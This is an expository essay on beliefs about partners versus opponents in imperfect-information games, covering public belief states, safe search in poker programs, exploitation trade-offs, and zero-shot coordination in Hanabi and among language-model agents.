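The mathematics of games with hidden information suggests that an agent may have to treat its beliefs about a partner's policy differently from its beliefs about an opponent's, even if it knows exactly what each one wants. Partners can agree on their policies in advance and then rely on each other to follow them, but an opponent may gain by departing from any policy the agent relies on. The single-method view leaves out this difference, because it holds that an agent that mistrusts an honest partner only needs a better prior.

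### Why the value of a move depends on earlier policies

A chess player can judge a position by looking ahead, and how the pieces got there hardly matters. A program can therefore solve such a game by working backwards from the last move.

This method fails when information is hidden. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give the example of cooperative matching pennies, in which both players earn 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Blue picks first, and Red picks without seeing Blue's choice. If Blue picks Heads with probability *p*, Red earns *p* on average from Heads and 1 − *p* from Tails, so the most Red can expect is max(*p*, 1 − *p*). This ranges from 1/2 to 1, so the value of Red's decision depends on Blue's policy even though Red moves last. Sokota and colleagues call this the backward dependence problem.

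The competitive version has the same problem. If Red wins 1 by matching and Blue wins 1 by not matching, Red's last move is still worth max(*p*, 1 − *p*). Poker players face this problem whenever they bluff, because a bluff works better if the opponent thinks bluffs are rare. The disagreement is about whether the same solution works for both partners and opponents.

### Solving a team's problem as if policies were public

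The usual solution is to include beliefs in the description of the position. A public belief state is the distribution over all players' hidden information, given what everyone has seen and the policies the players are assumed to follow. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example from Kuhn poker, in which two players each receive one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose the first player always checks (declines to bet) with a jack or a queen, and checks two-thirds of the time with a king. After a check, the jack, queen and king have weights of 1, 1 and 2/3, so someone who sees only the betting gives them probabilities of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. A second player who holds the queen can also rule out that card, which leaves 0.6 for the jack and 0.4 for the king.

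*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with an imaginary referee. Two players each have one of 52 possible cards, but only the referee can see them. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with every possible card. The referee looks at the player's actual card and draws an action using the probabilities announced for it. Both players then update their beliefs about that card with Bayes' rule. Neither player has private information in this game, so a program can search it like chess, although a position now includes 104 probabilities and a move consists of 156.

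For common-payoff games, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, proved that solving the public game in place of the original does not lower the best payoff the players can achieve. They imagine a coordinator who has only the information that all the players share. Because a good action also depends on a player's private information, the coordinator gives each player a prescription instead of an action. A prescription is a rule that assigns an action to everything the player might privately know.

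In their smallest example, two players see a shared signal and each also sees a private one. Every signal has two possible values, and each player has two actions. A player's policy must cover four combinations of signals, so there are 16 policies per player and 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator sees the shared signal first, then needs only a rule for how each player responds to their private signal. Each player has four possible rules, so there are 16 pairs to compare for each value of the shared signal, or 32 in total. Nayyar and colleagues showed that every team policy has a counterpart in the coordinator's problem with the same expected cost, and vice versa, so the coordinator's best plan is also the team's best plan.

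Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021) point out in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* that a team can do without an actual coordinator if each player runs an identical copy of the coordinator's program. The copies receive the same public observations, so they issue the same prescriptions, and the players don't have to announce anything during play. In cooperative matching pennies, Red's copy includes Blue's prescription. If that prescription is Heads, Red knows that *p* is 1 and picks Heads too. Red's belief about Blue's policy is correct because the same program produced both policies.

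Using public belief states helps in practice, at least in small games. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues compared a standard learning method that used them with five methods that did not, on six tiny games modelled on Hanabi. The first method solved all six games, while the others each solved between one and four. However, the number of prescriptions grows very quickly. Garrido-Merchán calculates that three agents, each with eight possible private observations and four actions, have about 280 trillion combinations of prescriptions to choose from at a single step.

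### Why the same solution can fail against an opponent

Garrido-Merchán presents the cooperative and zero-sum versions of this construction as one theorem and argues that it depends on what each player knows rather than on the players' payoffs. If fully correct, this would strongly support the single-method view. Garrido-Merchán is right that the beliefs follow from Bayes' rule in both cases and that the value of the game is the same whether or not the players announce their policies. But Garrido-Merchán also states that an equilibrium of the public game gives an equilibrium of the original zero-sum game, and Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues had already shown that this can be false.

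Their example, which comes from Brown and colleagues, is rock-paper-scissors with double stakes whenever either player picks Scissors. These are Player 1's payoffs:

| | Player 2: Rock | Player 2: Paper | Player 2: Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Rock** | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| **Player 1: Paper** | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| **Player 1: Scissors** | −2 | 2 | 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose Rock with probability 0.4, Paper with 0.4 and Scissors with 0.2. Every action earns 0 on average against this policy. On average, Rock loses 0.4 to Paper and wins 0.4 from Scissors, Paper wins 0.4 from Rock and loses 0.4 to Scissors, and Scissors loses 0.8 to Rock and wins 0.8 from Paper.

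Now suppose Player 1 must announce its policy first. It announces the equilibrium policy, because Player 2 could profit from any other. Every reply then earns 0, so Player 2 may as well play Paper every time. In the public game this is an equilibrium, since Player 1 has already committed. But in the original game Player 1 makes no commitment, so it can switch to Scissors and win 2 every round.

When Player 2 chose Paper, its belief about Player 1's policy was correct, but it mistakenly treated that policy as fixed. Sokota and colleagues say that in the public game, later players can "slack off" because earlier players can no longer punish them. This does no harm in a common-payoff game, because no player would gain by punishing another.

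A program can make this mistake through ordinary search. Brown and colleagues describe a search for the second player in a modified Rock-Paper-Scissors, which estimates that the first player chooses Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities 0.4001, 0.3999 and 0.2. Against that policy, Paper earns an average of 0.0001 and no reply earns more, so the program may play Paper every time because of a rounding error.

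The failure can be as bad as a game's rules allow. In another example from Sokota and colleagues, Red first secretly chooses a fair game or a rigged one. Blue then either leaves with 0 or picks a side of a coin, and Red picks a side without seeing Blue's. In the fair game, Blue wins 1 if the sides match and Red wins 1 if they don't. In the rigged game, Red wins 1 whatever the players pick. Blue's only equilibrium policy is to leave.

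If the players announce their policies, however, there is an equilibrium in which Red chooses the fair game, Blue tosses a coin, and Red picks Heads. Red would gain nothing by announcing a rigged game, because Blue would leave. Without announcements, both policies are easy to exploit. Red could win every round by rigging the game, because Blue always stays. Blue could also win every round by picking Heads, because Red always plays fair and picks Heads.

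### Keeping the second player safe

One repair is to let the imagined opponent take a fixed payoff instead of playing on. DeepStack and Libratus, two poker programs that beat professional players, do this when planning the rest of a hand. The payoff, which Sokota and colleagues call an opt-out value, can differ for each set of cards the opponent might hold. The programs then search for a policy that gives the opponent little reason to play on.

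We can see how this works in the modified rock-paper-scissors. Suppose that Player 1 has secretly picked an action and may take 0 rather than play on. If Player 2 plans to play Paper, a Player 1 that picked Scissors will stay and win 2, while one that picked Rock will take the 0. To avoid losing, Player 2 must ensure that none of Player 1's actions earns more than 0. If Player 2 plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities *r*, *q* and *s*, this requires:

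- against Rock, 2*s* − *q* ≤ 0
- against Paper, *r* − 2*s* ≤ 0
- against Scissors, 2*q* − 2*r* ≤ 0

Together these mean that *q* ≥ 2*s* ≥ *r* ≥ *q*, so *r* and *q* must both equal 2*s*. The only such policy is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which is the equilibrium.

Sokota and colleagues note two drawbacks of opt-out values: a program has to estimate them separately from its ordinary self-play, and a tiny change in them can cause a large change in the policy. According to Brown and colleagues, constraints of this kind also made programs play worse in practice, so every competitive poker program before theirs relied at least partly on unsafe search.

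Brown and colleagues' own program, ReBeL, uses no such constraints. Its search repeatedly adjusts both players' policies with a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run does about as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight. The policy at any one step may be easy to beat, but the average over all steps approaches an equilibrium. When ReBeL plays, it picks one step at random and assumes that both players are following their policies from that step. It may then play Rock with certainty, which is fine as long as the random pick had a 40% chance of leading to Rock. The opponent doesn't know which step ReBeL picked, so it effectively faces the average policy.

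As a result, ReBeL acts on beliefs about its opponent that are usually false, because a human opponent does not follow a policy from a randomly chosen step of ReBeL's search. The beliefs are useful because they make ReBeL hard to exploit, whether or not they predict what the opponent will do. An observer who inferred these beliefs from ReBeL's choices would learn little about how well it can predict a real opponent's actions.

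ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, by an estimated 165 thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69 thousandths. ReBeL used much less expert knowledge than earlier programs. DeepStack had learned to value public belief states by training on randomly generated ones, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go from boards with stones placed at random. ReBeL instead trained on belief states that arose when it played itself. In a simplified version of hold'em, a network trained on random belief states learned nothing useful.

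ReBeL must follow the policy it found until the end of the part of the game it searched, even if searching again would be better. It must also run as many search steps in play as it did in training.

### How deep the difference is

Sokota and colleagues propose a third repair, rewarding randomness. Each player receives a small bonus equal to α times the entropy of its policy, a measure of unpredictability that is highest when all actions are equally likely. This makes the best reply unique, with each action's probability proportional to e^(payoff/α). A slightly better action gets a slightly higher probability, and tied actions get equal probabilities instead of leaving the player free to choose any mix of them.

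In the modified rock-paper-scissors with α = 0.1, both players' equilibrium probabilities become about 0.413 for Rock, 0.386 for Paper and 0.201 for Scissors:

| Player 2's action | Average payoff against this policy | e^(payoff/0.1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.017 | 1.19 | 0.413 |
| Paper | 0.010 | 1.11 | 0.386 |
| Scissors | −0.055 | 0.58 | 0.201 |

Player 1's policy is now slightly off the original equilibrium, just enough to make Player 2 want to mix its actions in nearly the right proportions. Even the best opponent wins less than 0.02 per round against this policy, compared with 2 against a player that always picks Paper. A smaller α reduces the opponent's winnings further. Sokota and colleagues proved that when both games include such a bonus, every equilibrium of the public game is also an equilibrium of the original game, and that it can be made as close to unexploitable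 as desired.

The researchers tested this on the modified rock-paper-scissors and on Kuhn poker. Without a bonus, the learned policies remained easy to exploit in the original games, even though those for rock-paper-scissors approached an equilibrium of the public game. When they gradually reduced the bonus towards zero, exploitability in the original games also fell towards zero.

If an arbitrarily small bonus makes the public game safe to solve, then ties between replies caused the failure, not the form of the beliefs. This weakens the case for a deep difference between modelling partners and modelling opponents. The single-method view is therefore right about how to represent and update beliefs, at least in common-payoff and two-player zero-sum games.

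But only a team needs these beliefs to be true for its solution to work. A team's beliefs about its members' policies are true as long as the members run the program they agreed on. An opponent has made no such agreement, so a program that assumes the opponent is playing the equilibrium may be quite wrong. The program is still safe, because an equilibrium policy guarantees the value of the game against any opponent.

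### Exploitation and safety

An equilibrium policy is safe, but it can win much less than is possible against an opponent with bad habits. To win as much as possible, an agent has to model those habits and respond to them. A simple betting game shows the risk of doing so.

There are 2 chips in the pot. The bettor is equally likely to have a strong hand or a weak one, and the caller has a middling hand that beats only the weak ones. The bettor always bets 1 chip with a strong hand and sometimes bluffs by betting with a weak one. If there is no bet, the caller wins the pot. After a bet, the caller can fold, which earns nothing more, or call, which wins 3 chips against a bluff and loses 1 against a strong hand. If the bettor bluffs with a fraction *b* of weak hands, Bayes' rule gives a probability of *b*/(1 + *b*) that a bet is a bluff:

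| Share of weak hands that the bettor bluffs with | Probability that a bet is a bluff | Average result of calling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 |
| One-third | 1/4 | 0 |
| Half | 1/3 | +1/3 |

If the bettor bluffs with one-third of weak hands, the caller is indifferent between calling and folding. If the bettor bluffs with half of them, each call earns one-third of a chip on average, so a caller who knows this should always call. But if the bettor notices and stops bluffing, each call loses one chip.

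The caller's equilibrium policy is to call two-thirds of the time. A bluff then wins 2 chips one-third of the time and loses 1 chip two-thirds of the time, so the bettor gains nothing by bluffing more or less often. These are the caller's average winnings per hand, including the hands in which there is no bet:

| Caller's policy | Bettor never bluffs | Bettor bluffs with one-third | Bettor bluffs with half |
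|---|---|---|---|
| Never call | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Call two-thirds of the time | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Always call | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The values in the middle row are all the same, so this caller doesn't need to know how often the bettor bluffs. Always calling earns 0.08 more per hand than that policy if the caller correctly believes that the bettor bluffs half the time, but 0.17 less if the bettor has stopped bluffing. A bettor might bluff too often on purpose to encourage calls, and then stop.

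Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how serious this problem is in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They observed several poker programs, built a model of each and computed an approximate best response to it. Against A60, a very weak program, the response computed for it won 2,170 thousandths of a small bet per hand, while a near-equilibrium program won only 93. But the same response lost between 305 and 701 to each of the seven other programs they tried, compared with the 750 a player loses by folding every hand.

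Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise, the restricted Nash response. To compute it, the agent assumes its opponent follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise does whatever hurts the agent most. When *p* is 0 the agent plays an equilibrium policy, and when *p* is 1 it plays a best response to the model. The researchers proved that for every *p* above 0, the resulting policy is a best response to the model among policies that can lose at most some amount ε relative to the value of the game.

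In the betting game, suppose the modelled bettor bluffs with half its weak hands. When *p* is below 2/3, the free part of the imagined opponent can bluff rarely enough to bring the overall rate down to one-third, so the caller still calls two-thirds of the time. When *p* is above 2/3, the overall rate stays too high even if the free part never bluffs, and the caller should always call. When *p* is exactly 2/3, any calling rate from two-thirds to always is a solution, and within that range each extra chip the caller hopes to gain per hand puts two chips at risk.

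The trade-off between exploiting an opponent and being exploitable is better in larger games. Johanson and colleagues found that an agent could become much less exploitable while giving up only a little of its gain against the modelled opponent. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, found the same in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game. Against one opponent that called too often, a restricted response with *p* at 0.5 achieved 46% of the gain of a full best response and was only 6% as exploitable.

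Li and Huang's agent starts with an equilibrium policy and counts the opponent's actions. When the counts clearly differ from equilibrium play, it computes restricted responses to a cautious model of the opponent. Before playing a response, the agent calculates the most that a perfect opponent could win against that response, and rejects it if the amount exceeds a set limit. This calculation doesn't use the model, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's gains but cannot make it play a response that exceeds the limit.

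They tested this with an opponent that first played badly and then switched to the best response against the agent. With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, the agent lost an average of 0.009, compared with 1.25 without a budget. They also tried a simpler compromise, playing a full best response to the model half the time and the equilibrium policy the other half. This earned about as much as the budgeted agent against fixed opponents, but a perfect opponent could have won 2.04 chips per hand against it. When the model is close to equilibrium, many actions are nearly equally good, but a best response plays only one of them, like the player who always picks Paper.

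However, playing safely reduced the agent's winnings. Across 24 fixed opponents, the budgeted agent gained an average of 0.21 chips per hand, compared with 1.17 for an agent that knew each opponent's policy exactly. Small deviations spread across many decisions were especially hard to detect. The agent had begun to exploit only one of the twelve opponents with such deviations after 800 hands, and seven after 5,000.

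Other researchers have made the trade-off more flexible. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) combines restricted responses with search that looks only a limited number of moves ahead. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes earlier work in which an agent varies ε during repeated play and still guarantees its safety. One way to do this is to risk only what the agent has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. In the betting game, a bettor who never bet with strong hands would give the equilibrium caller an extra 0.33 chips per hand, twice what the caller risks by always calling.

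### What a wrong belief costs

Some games have several equilibria, and players may have different ones in mind. In two-player zero-sum games this does no harm, because equilibrium policies are interchangeable. If each player picks a policy from a different equilibrium, the two policies still form an equilibrium. Let *v* be the value of the game to Player 1. Any equilibrium policy for Player 1 guarantees at least *v*, and any equilibrium policy for Player 2 holds Player 1 to at most *v*. When both players use equilibrium policies, Player 1 therefore gets exactly *v*, and neither player can do better by changing policy alone. These guarantees do not cover the player who always picks Paper, because that policy is a best response to an equilibrium policy but is not part of any equilibrium.

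Common-payoff games lack this property. In cooperative matching pennies, both playing Heads is an equilibrium and so is both playing Tails. If one player follows the first and the other follows the second, they never match and earn 0 instead of 1, even though each policy is part of an optimal solution. Garrido-Merchán similarly argues that solving a team's problem centrally gives the highest payoff the team can reach, but if several joint actions achieve it, separate agents still need to know which one the others will choose.

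A team can also get stuck in an equilibrium that is bad for everyone. Suppose that two partners earn 10 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If each is certain that the other will choose B, both choose B, so their beliefs are correct and neither can do better by changing alone. Nayyar and colleagues warn that improving one player's policy at a time can lead to this outcome. A little doubt would be enough to make the partners switch, because A is better for either of them if they think there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that the other will choose it.

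A player who tosses a coin at matching pennies will match half the time on average, whether the other player is a partner or an opponent. No policy can do better against a competent opponent, but two partners who each knew what the other would do could match every time. A player therefore doesn't need to know an opponent's policy to get the full value of the game, whereas not knowing a partner's policy can reduce what both players get. This may partly explain why random estimates of what the listener knew did more damage in BEDA's cooperative search than in its burglar game, though the two tasks also differed in other ways.

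A partner who notices an agent's false belief has reason to correct it, while an opponent has reason to exploit it and perhaps encourage it. The agent should therefore be willing to act on a reasonable guess about a partner, especially if the partner can adapt, but should limit how much it risks on a similar guess about an opponent. This can hold even if the agent assigns the same probabilities in both cases.

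In a zero-sum game between two players, or between two teams that can coordinate fully, an equilibrium policy protects each side even if the other departs from the equilibrium. With three separate players, opposed interests are not enough to make the policy safe, because two players can hurt the third by changing their policies together, even if the payoffs add up to zero. In mixed-motive games, an equilibrium policy may not protect a player against an opponent who departs from the equilibrium, and the players may also fail to settle on the same equilibrium. Negotiators can therefore lose by trusting the other side too much or by failing to coordinate with it.

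## How much to read into a partner's actions

In the earlier hint example, the player's estimate of the probability that a card was playable could end anywhere from 0.10 to 1, depending on the policy the player assumed the partner was following. A player who reads too little into a partner's action wastes information, and one who reads too much into it may act on something the partner never meant. Either mistake hurts both partners, because they share the payoff.

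The problem is hardest when the partners have never played together. In zero-shot coordination, separately developed agents must work together from the first move. Their developers may have agreed on a general training method, but not on how to play the particular game.

### Conventions in Hanabi

Much of this research uses Hanabi, the game in the hint example, where players cannot see their own cards. Two to five players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to tell a partner which cards in their hand are of a particular colour or rank. Hints must be true. Players regain a token when they discard a card or complete a stack. Each correct play scores a point, up to 25, but three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

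In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. This is too few to tell the players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play, so good players rely on conventions, which are shared but arbitrary rules that give an action a meaning beyond its literal content. A simple convention is to hint only at playable cards. A more advanced one is the finesse, which can get two cards played with one hint. Suppose Ann tells Cal that he holds a 2, and Cal is about to play it, although the 1 of that colour is not yet on the table. Ben, who plays before Cal, can see that this would be a mistake. He reasons that Ann would have given the hint only if he held the missing 1, so he plays his newest card without having received any hint about it.

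Learning programs usually develop conventions through self-play, or training with copies of themselves. To test whether these conventions work with strangers, researchers use cross-play, pairing agents from separate training runs. Bard and colleagues found that two-player agents that scored 20 or more with their own copies did much worse with each other, and some scored almost nothing with any other partner. One agent used colour hints to mean that the partner's fourth card was safe to discard, while another used them to show which card to play. Either rule works well if both partners use it.

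Hand-written programs have the same difficulty. SmartBot assumes that its partners are also running SmartBot when it draws conclusions from their moves. With other partners, it can rule out every possible value for one of its own cards.

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, measured how much an agent's success with a new partner depends on that partner's similarity to its training partner. For 900 pairings of Hanabi agents, they estimated how often the two partners would make the same move. Scores rose almost linearly with this similarity, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. A self-play agent in effect acts as if every partner were its training partner, and it does well to the extent that the new partner plays the same way.

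### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, asked whether an agent could play as well as possible without assuming any conventions. In self-play, an agent uses the same policy to interpret a partner's past moves and to predict its future ones. In off-belief learning, the agent interprets past moves as if everyone had followed a fixed policy, π₀, but plans as if everyone will follow π₁, the policy it is learning.

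The simplest π₀ moves at random. A random player's choice of hint says nothing about the cards, so the agent is left with what the hint literally shows. Let τ be a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards, and let *o*₁ to *o*ₜ be what the player has observed. The grounded belief is

B(τ) = P(τ) × P(*o*₁ | τ) × … × P(*o*ₜ | τ) / (the sum of the same product over every possible history)

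The full version of Bayes' rule also multiplies by the probability of each move the partner made. If π₀ ignores the partner's private information, this probability is the same for every history that fits the observations, so it cancels.

The agent then values its situation by averaging over the histories it considers possible:

V(π₀→π₁) = the average of V(π₁, τ), with τ drawn from the belief that π₀ implies

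Here V(π₁, τ) is the players' expected score from τ onwards if they all follow π₁. Hu and colleagues call the average a counterfactual value because it assumes that the players followed one policy in the past and will follow another in the future. The agent computes such a value *Q* for each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^(*Q*/T). The entropy bonus in the modified rock-paper-scissors produced the same rule, with α in place of T.

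Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game. Alice sees an animal that is hidden from Bob and is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can end the game for a shared reward of 1, switch on a light that Bob can see, leave the light off, or give up 5 in reward to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal. Bob can then end the game for 0.5 or guess the animal, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

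If Bob interprets the light as a random player's choice, a guess is worth 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5. If he sees the animal, he guesses correctly and the pair earn 10 − 5 = 5. Alice therefore removes the barrier. She could earn 10 with the light if Bob knew her code, but two codes are equally good and nothing in the game tells him which one she is using.

All ten of Hu and colleagues' level-1 agents found this solution. Ten self-play agents each settled on one of the two codes. When agents from different runs were paired, their codes matched about half the time, and they scored 10 when the codes matched and −10 when they didn't.

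The researchers proved that for any π₀ and any T above 0 there is exactly one π₁. The proof works backwards from the last move. Beliefs at that move depend only on π₀, so each action has a fixed value and the rule gives it a fixed probability. Each earlier move then depends only on π₀ and the later moves already solved. This avoids the problem from the previous section, where the value of a late move depended on the policy being learned for earlier ones. Agents that train separately with the same π₀ and T should therefore arrive at the same policy.

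A unique policy can still perform poorly. The proof requires players to move one at a time, so in cooperative matching pennies one player must choose first, and the second can't see that choice. If the second player assumes that the first chose at random, Heads and Tails look equally good, so it picks at random. The first player then has no reason to prefer either side, and they match only half the time.

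Hu and colleagues let agents read more into actions by repeating the procedure. A level-1 agent interprets past moves as random, a level-2 agent interprets them as a level-1 agent's moves, and so on. Level-1 agents tend to share facts about useful cards, so a level-2 agent infers that a card its partner hints at is probably useful. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, the level-2 agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to make it. Hu and colleagues proved that agents at each level do at least as well with copies of themselves as agents one level below do with theirs, apart from a loss of at most T/e per move, which vanishes as T approaches 0.

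Hanabi has too many possible histories to list, so the researchers trained a network to predict a player's hand from what the player had seen, assuming that π₀ had chosen the earlier moves. On each turn during training, the agent samples a hand from this network, simulates its own move and its partner's reply, and learns from the result. Hu and colleagues say that giving an ordinary self-play learner grounded beliefs as an extra input would not work, because the agents would still invent conventions.

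### Other methods and the Hanabi scores

A cognitive hierarchy also builds levels on a random player, but each level treats the level below as its partner in both the past and the future. This makes cooperation hard to start. A random Bob who sees the animal earns (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.17, on average. Removing the barrier is therefore worth −4.83 to a level-1 Alice, so she ends the game. In Hu and colleagues' runs, the higher levels immediately adopted arbitrary light codes. One likely reason is that a level-2 Bob never gets a turn in training, because his partner Alice always ends the game.

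Other-play, an earlier method, trains agents to play well even if equivalent parts of the game are relabelled. In Hanabi this means shuffling the colours, which rules out conventions such as "a red hint means play your second card". The designer has to list these symmetries, and many conventions do not depend on them. Agents trained with other-play usually learned to mark a playable card by hinting its rank, but one of twelve in the original study used colour.

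Hu and colleagues compared these methods in two-player Hanabi. SAD is a standard self-play method, and "*k*-level" is their version of a cognitive hierarchy. Clone Bot is a network that imitates people's moves in 240,954 online games. Rank Bot and Colour Bot each prefer one kind of hint.

| Agent | Own copy | Separately trained copy | Clone Bot | Rank Bot | Colour Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 | 7.29 | 0.18 |
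| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| *k*-level | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 | 14.80 | 12.36 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

The grounded level scored 20.92 out of 25 without any conventions, and almost the same when paired with a separately trained copy. It had enough information to identify both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards it played. Conventions therefore add about three points when agents are well matched, much less than the 21 points SAD lost when its partner's conventions differed.

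Other-play agents did well with each other but scored only 8.55 with Clone Bot. They scored high with Rank Bot, as expected, because Rank Bot is also an other-play agent. With three players, other-play fell to 17.36 in cross-play, while level 4 reached 23.02.

Cross-play scores also depend heavily on the details of training. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, SAD agents averaged 14.12 with each other, rather than 2.52, and other-play lowered the cross-play scores of all three methods they combined it with. By contrast, replacing one in five of the training partner's moves with a random one late in training raised one method's score from 7.70 to 11.38. An agent trained this way still learns conventions, but also learns not to rely on them completely.

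### Where people and agents use conventions

A drop in score shows that two agents' conventions differ, but not what the conventions are. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) locates them with a measure called the convention gap. Each time someone plays a card, a program calculates the exact probability that the play will fail, using only the literal meaning of the hints and the visible cards. The gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. For example, a player who makes ten plays, each with a 40% literal risk of failure, and fails once has a gap of 30 percentage points.

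The gap was 1.6 points for off-belief level 1 and rose with each level to 21.7 for level 5. For people it was 26.2, based on 9,017 plays from an online platform whose community publishes and teaches its conventions. A second collection of games from the same community gave 27.6. The steady rise across the levels suggests that the gap mostly measures what players read into hints. A positive gap alone does not prove that the players share a convention, because a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards also produces one.

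Three-quarters of level 5's gap came from agents playing a card right after a colour hint about it. A colour hint doesn't reveal a card's rank, so these plays had a literal failure risk of 41%, but only 0.8% failed. People did about as well on these plays.

The largest difference was in hints that prompt someone to play a *different* card, as in the finesse. When people played a card that no hint had pointed to, right after a colour hint about another card, the literal risk was 70% but the actual failure rate was 6%. Level 5 rarely made such plays and gained little from them. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that a hierarchy built on a fixed base policy may be unable to express this convention, because each level can only draw meaning from what the level below already does. If so, adding more levels would not produce a finesse.

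They also measured how much conventions add to the score by blocking them. When they stopped level 5 from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, its score fell by 2.0 points, and the agents often just played the card a turn later. Forbidding the agents from ever playing a card based on colour hints alone lowered the score by 5.8 points. Blocking eight common kinds of play together lowered it by 1.8 points, more than twice the total from blocking each separately, because when only one is blocked, a partner can often act on the same message in another way.

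### Reading too much and too little

Grounded play seems the obvious choice with strangers, but the evidence is less clear. Fukushima and Puphal paired agents from different levels:

| Agent | Partner at level 1 | Partner at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 21.09 | 19.33 |
| Level 2 | 21.37 | 22.84 |
| Level 5 | 19.33 | 24.16 |

The score of 22.84 is an average over 25 combinations of trained agents, and the comparable figure for levels 1 and 5 is 18.62. The other scores come mainly from one trained agent per level.

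Level 5 reads too much into level 1's hints. When it played a card immediately after a colour hint from level 1, the play failed 13.3% of the time. Level 1 ignores conventions, but a bad match still lowers its score because the two partners share the score. An agent choosing between levels 1 and 5 should choose level 5 if it thinks there is more than a 27% chance that its partner is at level 5. Level 2 is better than level 1 with either a level-1 or a level-5 partner, and better than level 5 unless the agent is more than about 60% sure that its partner is at level 5.

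The off-belief agents have related conventions because each level builds on the one below. With Rank Bot, whose conventions are less familiar to them, their scores peaked at level 2 and then fell. With Clone Bot their scores kept rising, so reading more into hints helped with a human-like partner. But Clone Bot is only a stand-in for people. Fukushima and Puphal trained a much smaller clone on 1,700 human games, and it learned the common colour-hint convention but not the finesse. A clone trained on the same number of level-5 games kept most of level 5's conventions.

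Strangers may also share conventions. In the human data, the convention gap was still 22 points among pairs who had only one recorded game together and whose players each appeared in no more than two games. These players had probably learned the same published system. How much a player should read into a hint therefore depends more on whether the partners learned from the same source than on whether they have played together.

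### Language models as strangers

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they might share conventions too. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nine small cooperative games. Some models chose each move from a written description of the game. Others wrote a program to play both roles, and the researchers then paired programs from different runs or different models. In the prompts, they told the models that the partner would be an independent agent.

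In the cat-and-dog game, programs averaged 9.75 when one program played both roles, 2.41 when paired with another program written by the same model, and −0.51 when paired with one written by a different model. Removing the barrier would have guaranteed 5. If Bob is sure to guess, using the light is better than removing the barrier only if Alice thinks he is more than 75% likely to interpret it her way, since 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) exceeds 5 when *p* is above 0.75.

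In their written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 justified the risk by treating an arbitrary code as obvious. Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that neither code was inherently better, but then decided that "on" would usually mean cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, thought it natural for "on" to mean dog.

Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy, which should have made a consistent code safe. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not infer the animal from the light.

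More capable models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the barrier, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always used the light. Among the newest models in the study, more reasoning raised the rate of removing the barrier from 0% to 74% for Claude Opus 5, but only from 6% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Labels sometimes provided a convention when the structure of a game did not. In one game with two equally good codes worth 10 and a safe option worth 8, programs written by different models averaged 9.5 because they independently matched the first letter with the first number. Off-belief learning cannot use such cues, so it would take the safe 8. But a convention based on alphabetical order can break when the labels are translated, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

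The researchers also tried adding an instruction to the prompt not to rely on any signal that could be swapped for an equivalent one. With it, every pairing of four models in the cat-and-dog game scored exactly 5. The instruction did harm in a ten-round version in which partners had time to establish a code:

| Model playing with its own copy | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 | 50.0 |
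| GPT-5.2 | 82.7 | 50.0 |

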